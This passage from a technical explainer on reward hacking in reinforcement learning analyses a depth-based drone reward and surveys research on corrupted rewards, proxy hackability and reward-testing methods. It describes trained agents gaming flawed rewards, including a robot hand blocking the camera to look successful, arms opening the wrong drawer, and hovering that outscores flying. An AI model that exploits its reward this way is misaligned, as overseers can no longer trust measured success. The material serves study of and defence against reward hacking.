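| Same, with the encoder retrained on stereo images | 63.8% |
| Same, with stereo and exact depth aligned | 77.5% |
| Same, with alignment and memory | 81.2% |
| Stereo depth in training and test | 78.8% |

Alignment changes the encoder, which compresses each depth image to 64 numbers, and leaves the policy as it is. A second network is trained to classify whether the numbers came from exact or stereo depth, and the encoder is trained to make the two indistinguishable. With 80 flights each, the differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. But training on stereo depth took about 50 hours, compared with 18 on exact depth, so alignment saves a lot of computation.

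Alignment also helped a real drone. Without it, the drone swerved among dense obstacles and collided twice. With it, the drone reached its target.

However, making two sets of numbers look alike does not make each estimate correct. If the stereo camera misses a pane of glass, the aligned encoder may produce the normal code for an open room, and the drone would then fly at the glass. The simulator's collision penalty remains correct during training, but it can't account for an error that first appears in real flight.

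### Discounting uncertain rewards

A designer who has to use estimated depth in the reward could give less weight to uncertain estimates. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a general method of this kind. The learning program keeps several estimates of each action's value and also collects several ratings of the reward. It then chooses actions by a score that falls as the estimates or ratings disagree more. With the settings used in the experiments, the score works out to

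$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement between the value estimates, and $\sigma_h$ measures disagreement between the ratings.

Singha tested this on a grid with "trap" squares, which give a reward but are not the goal. On the largest grid, a standard learning program visited traps 4,289.5 times on average in its last 100 episodes, and the new method reduced this to 274. Another comparison on the same grid gives 141 and 10 visits, a similar proportional reduction but with much lower totals.

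The agent that avoided the traps may not have done the task well. It averaged 1.23 points per episode, although reaching the goal was worth 10. Its remaining trap visits, at 4 points each, would alone have earned it about 11 points per episode. Unless other penalties were large, it can't have reached the goal often.

For a drone, the disagreement could come from several depth networks. Suppose that, in the glass example, half of them give the distance to the panel and half give the distance to the wall behind it. The scaled readings are then 0.019 and 0.394, with an average of 0.206 and a standard deviation of 0.188. If the depth networks are the only source of disagreement, the same discount reduces the reward from 0.206 to 0.174, so the drone still earns a positive reward for touching the glass. A stricter rule would end the episode if any network gave a distance below the threshold. That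 would catch this error but also cause more virtual crashes in open space.

The method assumes that large reward errors come with high uncertainty, but Singha acknowledges that value estimates can agree and still be wrong. Without the ratings, the agent visited more traps. The ratings came from simulated people, and none of the experiments used camera images. Keeping several value estimates made training take two to three times as much computation.

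There is a realistic risk that depth networks will agree on a wrong answer. When Jiang and colleagues gave the models the exact camera settings, at least six of the 11 failed on the same 7.3% of images. One reason may be that ten of the 11 use the same family of image encoders. If all the networks fail to detect a pane of glass and estimate the distance to the wall behind it, their disagreement is close to zero and the reward keeps its full weight.

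The drone needs information from a source other than the picture to detect such an error. Anwar and Raychowdhury note that most cheap drones already carry motion sensors, and a sudden jolt would indicate a collision whatever the depth map contained. If the program replaced the reward for that step with −1, the drone could learn from the collision, though it would still have to hit the glass first.

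## Does stronger training widen the gap between reward and goal?

Training can be stronger because it runs for more steps, uses a better learning algorithm or lets the policy move further from its starting behaviour. Stronger training helps at first, even with a flawed proxy reward, because an untrained drone crashes often and almost any sensible reward will teach it to crash less. Problems arise later, when the policy is good enough to find situations where the proxy and the true objective disagree.

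*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes other researchers' experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rise together, and then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. This collapse is not inevitable. The paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

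### Rewards read through a faulty sensor

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied what happens when a learning program sees a distorted version of the true reward. In each situation $s$ there is a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the program observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is the distortion in that situation. Where the sensor works, $C_s$ changes nothing. In front of a glass panel, it might turn a true reward of 0 into 0.4. Like the repeating depth errors described earlier, the distortion is the same on every visit.

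Everitt and colleagues measure the damage as regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for that environment. They first show that no learning method is reliably good without some limit on the distortions. Every environment has a counterpart in which the true reward is $1 - R(s)$ and a different distortion produces the same observed rewards. A policy behaves identically in both, so any true reward it gains in one is lost in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. Similarly, a drone can't tell from the reward alone whether a long view is an open corridor or a glass wall.

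A designer therefore has to assume something about the errors. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most $q$ situations have distorted rewards, that good situations are common, and that the agent can reach any situation and stay there. Even under these assumptions, they construct cases in which an agent that maximises the observed reward has a regret of $1 - 1/N$ per step, where $N$ is the number of situations that might be distorted. With 100 such situations, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do just as badly, because it has nothing to check the evidence against.

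They also ran an experiment on a small grid. One square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal squares, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty squares with a true reward of 0.1. The learning methods included Q-learning, the type of method NAVREN-RL uses, and quantilising, which picks at random among the squares whose observed reward is above a threshold instead of choosing the highest. The table gives average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs. The ranges cover three thresholds.

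| Goal squares | Q-learning, observed reward | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilising, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.05–0.38 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.50–0.62 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.67–0.77 |

The Q-learning agent found the distorted square and stayed there, although it would have earned more true reward on any empty square. Adding goal squares didn't help, because the distorted square still had the highest observed reward. Quantilising did better when there were more good squares.

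An example from a boat-racing game shows how little reward a designer might have to give up. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing, and never finished the race. Everitt and colleagues note that this scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted 20% less could choose among many winning routes. However, they say their general version of quantilising, for tasks where the agent has to keep moving, is unsuitable for practical use.

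Another remedy is to check the reward for one situation from other situations. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if it checks each situation either from a place where the sensor is known to work or from more than $2q$ places, where at most $q$ give wrong readings. If at most one viewpoint is wrong, three views of the same spot are enough because most of the readings will be correct. NAVREN-RL has no such check, since it computes each reward only from pictures taken on that step. Comparing viewpoints wouldn't help much if the depth network misses a glass panel from every angle.

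### Low error does not ensure low regret

A reward with a small average error is not necessarily safe to train on. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after training.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a drone can hover at any of 1,000 viewpoints and is rewarded for choosing a safe one. The reward is exact at 999 of them, and the highest reward among these is 0.6. The last viewpoint faces a glass panel. Its true reward is 0, but the reward computed from the depth network's estimate is 0.7. The average error is only 0.0007, yet a policy that maximises the computed reward will hover in front of the glass, with a regret of 0.6 per step.

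A drone that chose viewpoints at random would face the glass once in 1,000 choices and lose almost nothing because of the error. Training changes which pictures the drone sees, so the average error on pictures collected beforehand may not predict the error on those it sees afterwards very well. If the network had given the glass viewpoint a value of 0.5, the error would have been almost as large, but the best policy would not have changed.

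### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability doesn't depend on how training works. Let $J_1$ be the expected true return and $J_2$ the expected proxy return. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The round room from the earlier calculations contains such a pair, because NAVREN-RL's reward favours turning back and forth beside the wall, while the true objective favours flying.

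A proxy reward can leave out part of the goal and still be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward covers any two of the rooms, it never scores a worse result above a better one. If it covers only the attic, it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, so it is hackable.

When policies can act at random, far fewer proxies avoid reversing the true order of policies. Suppose the true reward is 1 for crossing a room, 0.5 for hovering and 0 for crashing, while the proxy gives 1, 0 and 0. Hovering and crashing get the same proxy reward, but the proxy never reverses the true order of these three behaviours. A drone that crosses the room on 20% of flights and crashes on the rest averages 0.2 on both rewards. Its proxy reward is therefore higher than that of hovering, although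 hovering has a true reward of 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Across all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof relies on expected return being a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The problem remains even among policies that nearly maximise the proxy.

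Skalse and colleagues found that, for a finite set of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The counts for just two policies, for example, always lie on one line. If the true reward prefers one of the two, any proxy that distinguishes between them either agrees with that preference or reverses it.

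NAVREN-RL's trained policy always takes the same action for the same picture, so the finite case describes it more closely. But the result guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and the round room shows that the depth reward isn't one.

Hackability is also only weak evidence that a reward will be hacked. It means that some change in policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, and that their definition is arguably too strict. They suggest limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation.

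### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* judges reward hacking against a base policy, such as a careful pilot's flying. It also offers a way to decide how much optimisation is safe. The designer measures the correlation $r$ between the proxy and true rewards over the steps the base policy takes.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward as the trained policy moves away from the pilot's behaviour. The penalty uses the quantity

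$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of time, with later steps discounted, that a policy spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose the pilot spends 1% of the time facing glass. By calculation, a policy that spends 2% of its time there has a $\chi^2$ of about 0.01, and one that spends half its time there has a $\chi^2$ of about 24.

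Many training methods for language models instead penalise differences in the actions chosen in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* argues that this can miss the consequences of those actions. For example, a drone might act like the pilot at every junction but one, where it turns into a glass-walled alcove and stays there.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every true reward that would have the given correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to do well under the worst of them. They prove that

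$$\text{true gain} \ge r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

where $m$ is the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy. Both gains are in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy.

The table applies this bound to an invented training run with a correlation of 0.8.

| Stage of training | Proxy gain $m$ | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
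| Middle | 0.7 | 1.5 | −0.04 |
| Late | 0.9 | 5.0 | −0.51 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, but the guarantee is gone by the middle of training. Once the bound is negative, the correlation no longer rules out that the drone has become worse than the pilot, though it may not have. With a correlation of 1, the second term is zero and every gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward.

The bound applies only if the trained policy stays within the situations and actions that the base policy covers. If the pilot never hovered in front of glass, the correlation places no limit on how bad hovering there could be. NAVREN-RL stores a pilot's steps and keeps training on them, but its reward doesn't penalise departing from the pilot's behaviour.

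Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than the method from *Correlated Proxies* in five test environments. But the designer still has to choose $r$, and setting it too high makes the guarantee too optimistic.

### Robots scored by camera

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes an early case of training against a camera's view. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. A person watched pairs of short video clips, all from the same angle, and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to success. The program learned a reward from these choices. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object.

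The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, which improved the information the reward was based on. The failure had depended on missing distance information, much like a drone's failure to detect glass.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a similar problem can go unnoticed while a robot's success rate is rising. They trained robot arms with Robometer, a published model that takes the instruction and eight frames from a video of the robot and estimates the probability that the robot succeeded. They used that probability as the reward.

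In the first task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues counted a wrong-object failure if the arm failed the task but opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. They judged the outcome from the simulator's record of drawer positions, so errors in the reward could not affect the count.

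The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward based on how far the middle drawer actually opened. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and the training recipe published with Robometer, which rewards progress as well as success. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

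| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer's reward increased success and wrong-object failures by about the same amount. When the reward was the true outcome, success rose at least as much as with Robometer, and the small change in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. This difference came from the reward, because the starting policy, the task and the amount of training were the same, and policies trained on the two rewards moved about equally far from the starting policy.

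Luo and colleagues also tested the policies on a real arm, without further training. Each condition had 120 trials, and each trained condition used policies from three training runs. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on the true outcome. The difference between the two trained conditions was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true outcome.

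### How the failures grew during training

Luo and colleagues ran a second drawer experiment with a different cabinet layout and a starting policy already trained on learned rewards, testing the policy every ten rounds. They compared Robometer's score alone with that score multiplied by the score of a small classifier they had trained on the simulator's records of success and failure. The table gives changes from the starting policy in percentage points.

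| Training rounds | Robometer: success | Robometer: wrong object | With classifier: success | With classifier: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

With Robometer alone, more training increased both success and wrong-object failures. Stopping early would have reduced these failures, but would also have lost most of the improvement in success. With the better reward, the same amount of training raised success without raising wrong-object failures.

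On the usual test, which compares a randomly chosen success with a randomly chosen failure, Robometer gave the success the higher score 85% of the time for the first starting policy. When the failure involved the wrong object, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall result was higher because 352 of the 424 failures were easy to recognise, as the arm had made little progress.

### Which outcomes become more common

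Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting behaviour. If $p_0(\tau)$ is the starting probability of an attempt $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ is its reward, the best policy under the penalty gives it a probability

$$p(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ allows stronger optimisation. When optimisation is weak, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it competes with.

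In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes scored well above average, so training made both more common and made attempts that achieved little less common. A reward can therefore make a bad outcome more common even if it ranks success highest.

The same calculation applies to a drone. Suppose that 20% of an early policy's flights are safe and get a reward of 0.7 each. Another 15% are near misses, in which an obstacle passes just outside the centre window, and get 0.65. The remaining 65% crash early and get 0.2. The average reward is about 0.37.

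Setting $1/\beta$ to 2 multiplies each share by $e^{2r}$. Once the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%, safe flights rise to about 35% and near misses to 24%, while early crashes fall to 42%. A designer who looked only at the share of safe flights would see a clear improvement.

Stronger optimisation can either remove the near misses or make them dominant, depending on which outcome scores higher. The table shows the same calculation with a reward of 0.75 for near misses. That value is plausible for a depth window, because the reading can jump when an obstacle leaves the window.

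| $1/\beta$ | Safe flights, near miss scores 0.65 | Near misses, scoring 0.65 | Safe flights, near miss scores 0.75 | Near misses, scoring 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 35% | 24% | 33% | 27% |
| 10 | 68% | 31% | 44% | 55% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% | 10% | 90% |

In the first case, near misses double and then nearly disappear as training gets stronger. In the second, safe flights also rise at first, but then fall below their starting level. The early results look almost the same in both cases, so a designer can't assume that further training will help just because the success rate is rising.

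These figures are only an illustration. NAVREN-RL has no penalty for moving away from its starting policy, and the formula only changes how often existing behaviours occur, while real training can also produce new ones. The robot-arm results are indirect evidence about drones, because Luo and colleagues tested learned rewards that confuse one object with another, not rewards computed from depth windows.

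### Predictions made before training

The rule requires only attempts by the starting policy, so Luo and colleagues could use it to predict the effects of training. They let the starting policy attempt the task, labelled each outcome and scored each attempt with the reward. If wrong-object attempts scored higher on average than the attempts they competed with, the team predicted that training would make wrong-object attempts more common. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

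Their second task tested the rule with different competing behaviors. A simulated arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed mainly with stacking the correct cube. The outcome depended on which position Robometer scored higher.

Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position. Luo and colleagues predicted that putting a nearly identical red decoy there would increase wrong-object stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted the opposite when the two cubes swapped places, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero, while success reached 88%.

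In a third arrangement, the correct cube was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer's score depended more on which cube the arm had stacked when the decoy was blue. The policy chose the same position with either decoy, and the first position scored higher on average. Wrong-object stacks again fell to zero, and the policy succeeded 84% of the time. Training with the same imperfect reward model therefore caused harm in one arrangement and worked well in two others.

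The table lists all nine predictions. "Re-rendered" refers to a corrected version of Robometer's reward.

| Task and reward | Predicted change in wrong-object outcomes | Before and after training | Predicted before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | Increase | 14% → 25% | No |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | Increase | 14% → 26% | Yes |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | Increase | 14% → 25% | Yes |
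| Drawer, second layout, Robometer | Increase | 17% → 20% | No |
| Drawer, re-rendered | No increase | 14% → 16% | Yes |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | Increase | 20% → 69% | Yes |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | No increase | 18% → 0% | Yes |
| Stacking, near-red or blue decoy in second position | No increase | 18% → 0% | Yes |
| Stacking, re-rendered | No increase | 20% → 0% | Yes |

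All nine predictions were correct when Luo and colleagues compared each result with training on the true outcome. For example, training on the re-rendered drawer reward produced no more wrong-object failures than training on the true outcome. The seven predictions made before training are stronger evidence than the other two, although they cover only two tasks and two reward models.

The rule predicts the direction of a change in success better than its size. For the second drawer layout, reweighting the starting attempts predicted that success would rise by 4.1 points under Robometer, but it rose by 8.4. With the classifier as the only reward, the predicted rise was 33.3 points, but the actual rise was 15.9.

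### When success falls

Strong optimisation also produced an outright collapse. In a separate set of experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the robot's policy fixed and used training only to select which of 24 fixed random noise patterns the policy would use to generate its movements. With so few patterns, training could concentrate on the highest-scoring ones.

In two drawer runs with one learning algorithm, Robometer's average score more than doubled, but successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Training on the true outcome with the same 24 patterns gave 54 and 58 successes, so good choices were available.

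This matches the drone calculation in which near misses score higher than safe flights. Across all the noise-selection experiments, only 11 of 20 training runs increased wrong-object failures, which is further evidence that a flawed reward doesn't always lead to more of the unwanted behaviour.

### Changing the reward instead of training less

The re-rendered reward removes the points that the arm earns for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, a program takes the simulator's stored scenes and moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original position. It then renders the eight frames again, and Robometer scores them. If the arm wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer closed.

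This reduced Robometer's average score for wrong-object failures in the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. After training, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the true outcome. On the real arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, success rose from 19% to 82%.

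To check that moving the objects back made the difference, Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again without moving anything, and wrong-object failures still increased in both tasks. They also tried a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre. Successful attempts often nudged another drawer, so this rule denied them the reward too, and successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

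A designer training a drone in simulation could make a similar correction by replacing glass with an opaque panel before the depth network processes the picture. But the simulator also has the drone's exact clearance, which is simpler to use as a reward. Re-rendering is more useful when success is hard to define in code but easy to judge from a picture. A system like NAVREN-RL can't use it, because it trains in a real building and has no stored scene to change.

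## How can a reward be tested before training?

A depth reward is a short program, so a designer can run it on invented scenes and recorded flights before any drone learns from it. The simplest tests require only a simulator and some arithmetic, while more demanding ones require a second reward for comparison or a person to judge many flights.

### Sliding an obstacle across the picture

In the test that takes the least work, the simulated drone stays still. The designer puts a box one metre in front of it, slides the box sideways a few centimetres at a time, and records two things at each position: the reward, and how much clearance the drone would have if it flew straight ahead. A negative clearance means the drone would hit the box.

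Anwar and Raychowdhury report no such sweep, so the table below is calculated from their formula. It assumes an AR.Drone facing a wall 5 metres away, a global depth of 6 metres, $n = 2$ and the scale of 0.075 per metre invented earlier. The reward is for a forward step that ends at this view.

| Near edge of the box, from the flight line | Clearance in passing | Centre window reads | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
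| 0 cm | −26 cm | 1 m | 0.075 |
| 10 cm | −16 cm | 1 m | 0.075 |
| 15 cm | −11 cm | 1 m | 0.075 |
| 20 cm | −6 cm | 5 m | 0.375 |
| 25 cm | −1 cm | 5 m | 0.375 |
| 30 cm | 4 cm | 5 m | 0.375 |

On a plot of reward against clearance, the reward would jump while the clearance was still negative.

The designer then repeats the sweep with other obstacles, running each sweep twice, once with the simulator's exact depth and once with the network's depth estimates from the simulator's picture. The next table is for a hypothetical network that estimates the depth of boxes correctly, gives glass the depth of the wall behind it and misses thin rods.

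| Obstacle one metre ahead | Reward, exact depth | Reward, estimated depth | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, straight ahead | 0.075 | 0.075 | None |
| Box, edge 20 cm to the side | 0.375 | 0.375 | Reward formula |
| Glass panel, straight ahead | 0.075 | 0.375 | Depth network |
| 7 mm rod, straight ahead, $n$ at 10 | 0.315 | 0.375 | Both |

Lowering $n$ to 2 would correct the rod's reward under exact depth but leave its reward under estimated depth at 0.375. A designer who tested only with estimated depth might change $n$, see no improvement and conclude that $n$ didn't matter.

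An error in the depth estimate can also hide a fault in the reward formula. If the network estimated the global depth at 3.8 metres instead of 6, the centre window would widen just enough to cover the drone's path at one metre. The sweep with estimated depth would then look fine, but the fault would reappear once someone installed a more accurate network.

A blank wall has no edge to slide across the picture, so the designer moves the wall closer instead and checks whether the virtual crash happens before contact. On the invented scale, the margin is less than a centimetre, so overestimating the distance by 4% is enough to prevent the virtual crash.

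A depth network may be more or less accurate on simulated pictures than on real ones. A designer can check this by putting the drone on a stand, placing a cardboard box at several distances, and comparing the network's estimates with tape measurements. But this tests only one view at a time, so it can't show whether a drone would get more reward by hovering than by flying.

### Flights whose order is obvious

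To find faults of that kind, the designer has to add up the rewards over whole flights. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes eight checks on a reward function, most of which need no training. Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied ten of these in detail.

One check is to compare the returns for two trips that everyone would rank the same way. A car that stays parked should get a higher return than one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return.

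NAVREN-RL's reward fails the same check. A drone that stays on the floor takes no steps and earns nothing. In a corridor with ten metres always in view, a drone that takes 50 forward steps and then has a virtual crash earns a calculated 36.5, which is 37.5 for the steps minus 1 for the crash.

In another check, the designer takes a flight with some unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return for both versions. If the original earns more, the reward has a loophole. For example, a drone beside the wall of the round room would earn 5.6 by making ten turns back and forth between the longest view and the next one. Ten forward steps from the same spot would earn 4.6, so the reward encourages the drone to stay.

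Knox and colleagues also looked for rewards that include hints, which encourage a particular way of reaching the goal instead of measuring whether the agent reached it. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Hints can be safe if the designer keeps them separate from the true reward and adds them in a form like potential-based shaping. None of the eight papers they examined closely on this point described such a separation. In NAVREN-RL, every part of the reward except the virtual crash is such a hint.

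The remaining checks can suggest a fault but don't prove one. A reward may leave out an outcome that matters or count one twice. The designer may also have adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained policy looked right, as had all eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues. A reward adjusted this way may suit only the learning algorithm, training length and test environment used.

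### How much crash risk the reward tolerates

A reward can put these trips in the right order and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues compare a safe option with a gamble. Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed. Staying parked and driving have the same expected return when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the return of a trip. If more than this share of trips succeed, driving earns more. Assuming that crashes happen halfway, the average distance per crash at this point is $\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5$ times the length of a trip.

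Knox and colleagues compared these distances with crash rates for American drivers. Under all nine rewards, a car could earn more by driving than by parking even if it crashed more often than drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. Under the strictest reward, this was still true of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimated those drivers do. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

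The same sum for NAVREN-RL needs some assumptions:

- Each flight lasts 100 steps, or ends in a virtual crash just after step 50.
- Future rewards count in full, and the lower readings just before the crash are ignored.
- The safe option is turning left and right towards the longest view, since hovering earns more than staying on the floor.

The returns are calculated from the average rewards per step in the earlier comparison of rooms and corridors.

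| Building | Full flight | Hovering | Crash halfway | Crash risk at which flying and hovering are equal | Distance per crash at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with 10 m always in view | 75.0 | 53.0 | 36.5 | 57% | 31 m |
| Closed corridor, 20 m long | 55.4 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 8% | 280 m |
| Round room, 8 m across | 30.0 | 56.1 | 14.0 | None | None |

In the long corridor, flying earns more than hovering even if more than half of flights end in a virtual crash. In the round room, hovering earns more even if the drone never crashes. The trained drone averaged 71.9 metres per flight in the real hallway. At that average, flying would earn more than hovering in the long corridor but less in the 20-metre one.

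Changing the crash penalty doesn't solve this. A designer would need a penalty of about −850 instead of −1 to make the two options equal at one crash per kilometre in the long corridor. In the 20-metre corridor, the same penalty would make them equal at one crash per nine kilometres. The tolerated crash rate varies with the building because the reward for flying depends on the view. NAVREN-RL also clips Q-values at −1, so a penalty of −850 would have the same effect in training as the current one.

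A large penalty can also cause trouble early in training, when the policy crashes so often that staying still is the best choice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

These sums cover only crashes that the program registers, so they leave out collisions with glass that the depth network misses.

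### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer with a simulator can also write the true objective as a reward, such as metres flown minus a penalty for each collision, and measure how much the depth reward differs from it. Subtracting one reward from the other at each step would be misleading, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping changes the difference without changing the best policy.

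Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a measure called EPIC that removes both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward $R$ into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are situations and $A$ is an action, all drawn at random. Any shaping in the original reward also appears in the averages with the opposite sign, so it cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance:

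$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.32 for a correlation of 0.8, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that training on the proxy can lose at most $16K\lVert R\rVert_2 D/(1-\gamma)$ of true return, where $D$ is the distance and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the true reward. $K$ is large if the best policies often take steps that are rare in the sample. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound is $1{,}600K\lVert R\rVert_2$ times the distance, so the guarantee is useful only when the distance is tiny.

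EPIC's random draws include impossible steps, such as a 45-degree turn that takes the drone from a hallway to a kitchen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such steps because they are unlike the training data. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which takes into account which situations can follow which.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use a different standard form. One version is

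$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big]$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that a fixed policy $\pi$ can expect from situation $s$, and $S'$ is a next situation that can actually follow. The result is how much better action $a$ is than what $\pi$ does on average. The method then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two.

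A STARC distance between two rewards is zero only if they rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy would raise the proxy return while losing a lot of true return. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

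The estimates are less reliable in continuous tasks, which are closer to flying. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was zero, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original reward. A designer could use these estimates to rank candidate rewards, but not to decide whether any is good enough.

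All of these measures need the true reward, and a designer who has it in a simulator can train on it directly. The measures are more useful when the final training will happen on a real drone. The designer could then compare several window sizes or values of $n$ in a simulated copy of the building and use the best one on the real drone.

### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

People can often tell which of two flights is better without being able to score either. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to calculate the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of flights, the program ranks them by return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

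$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only by return, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

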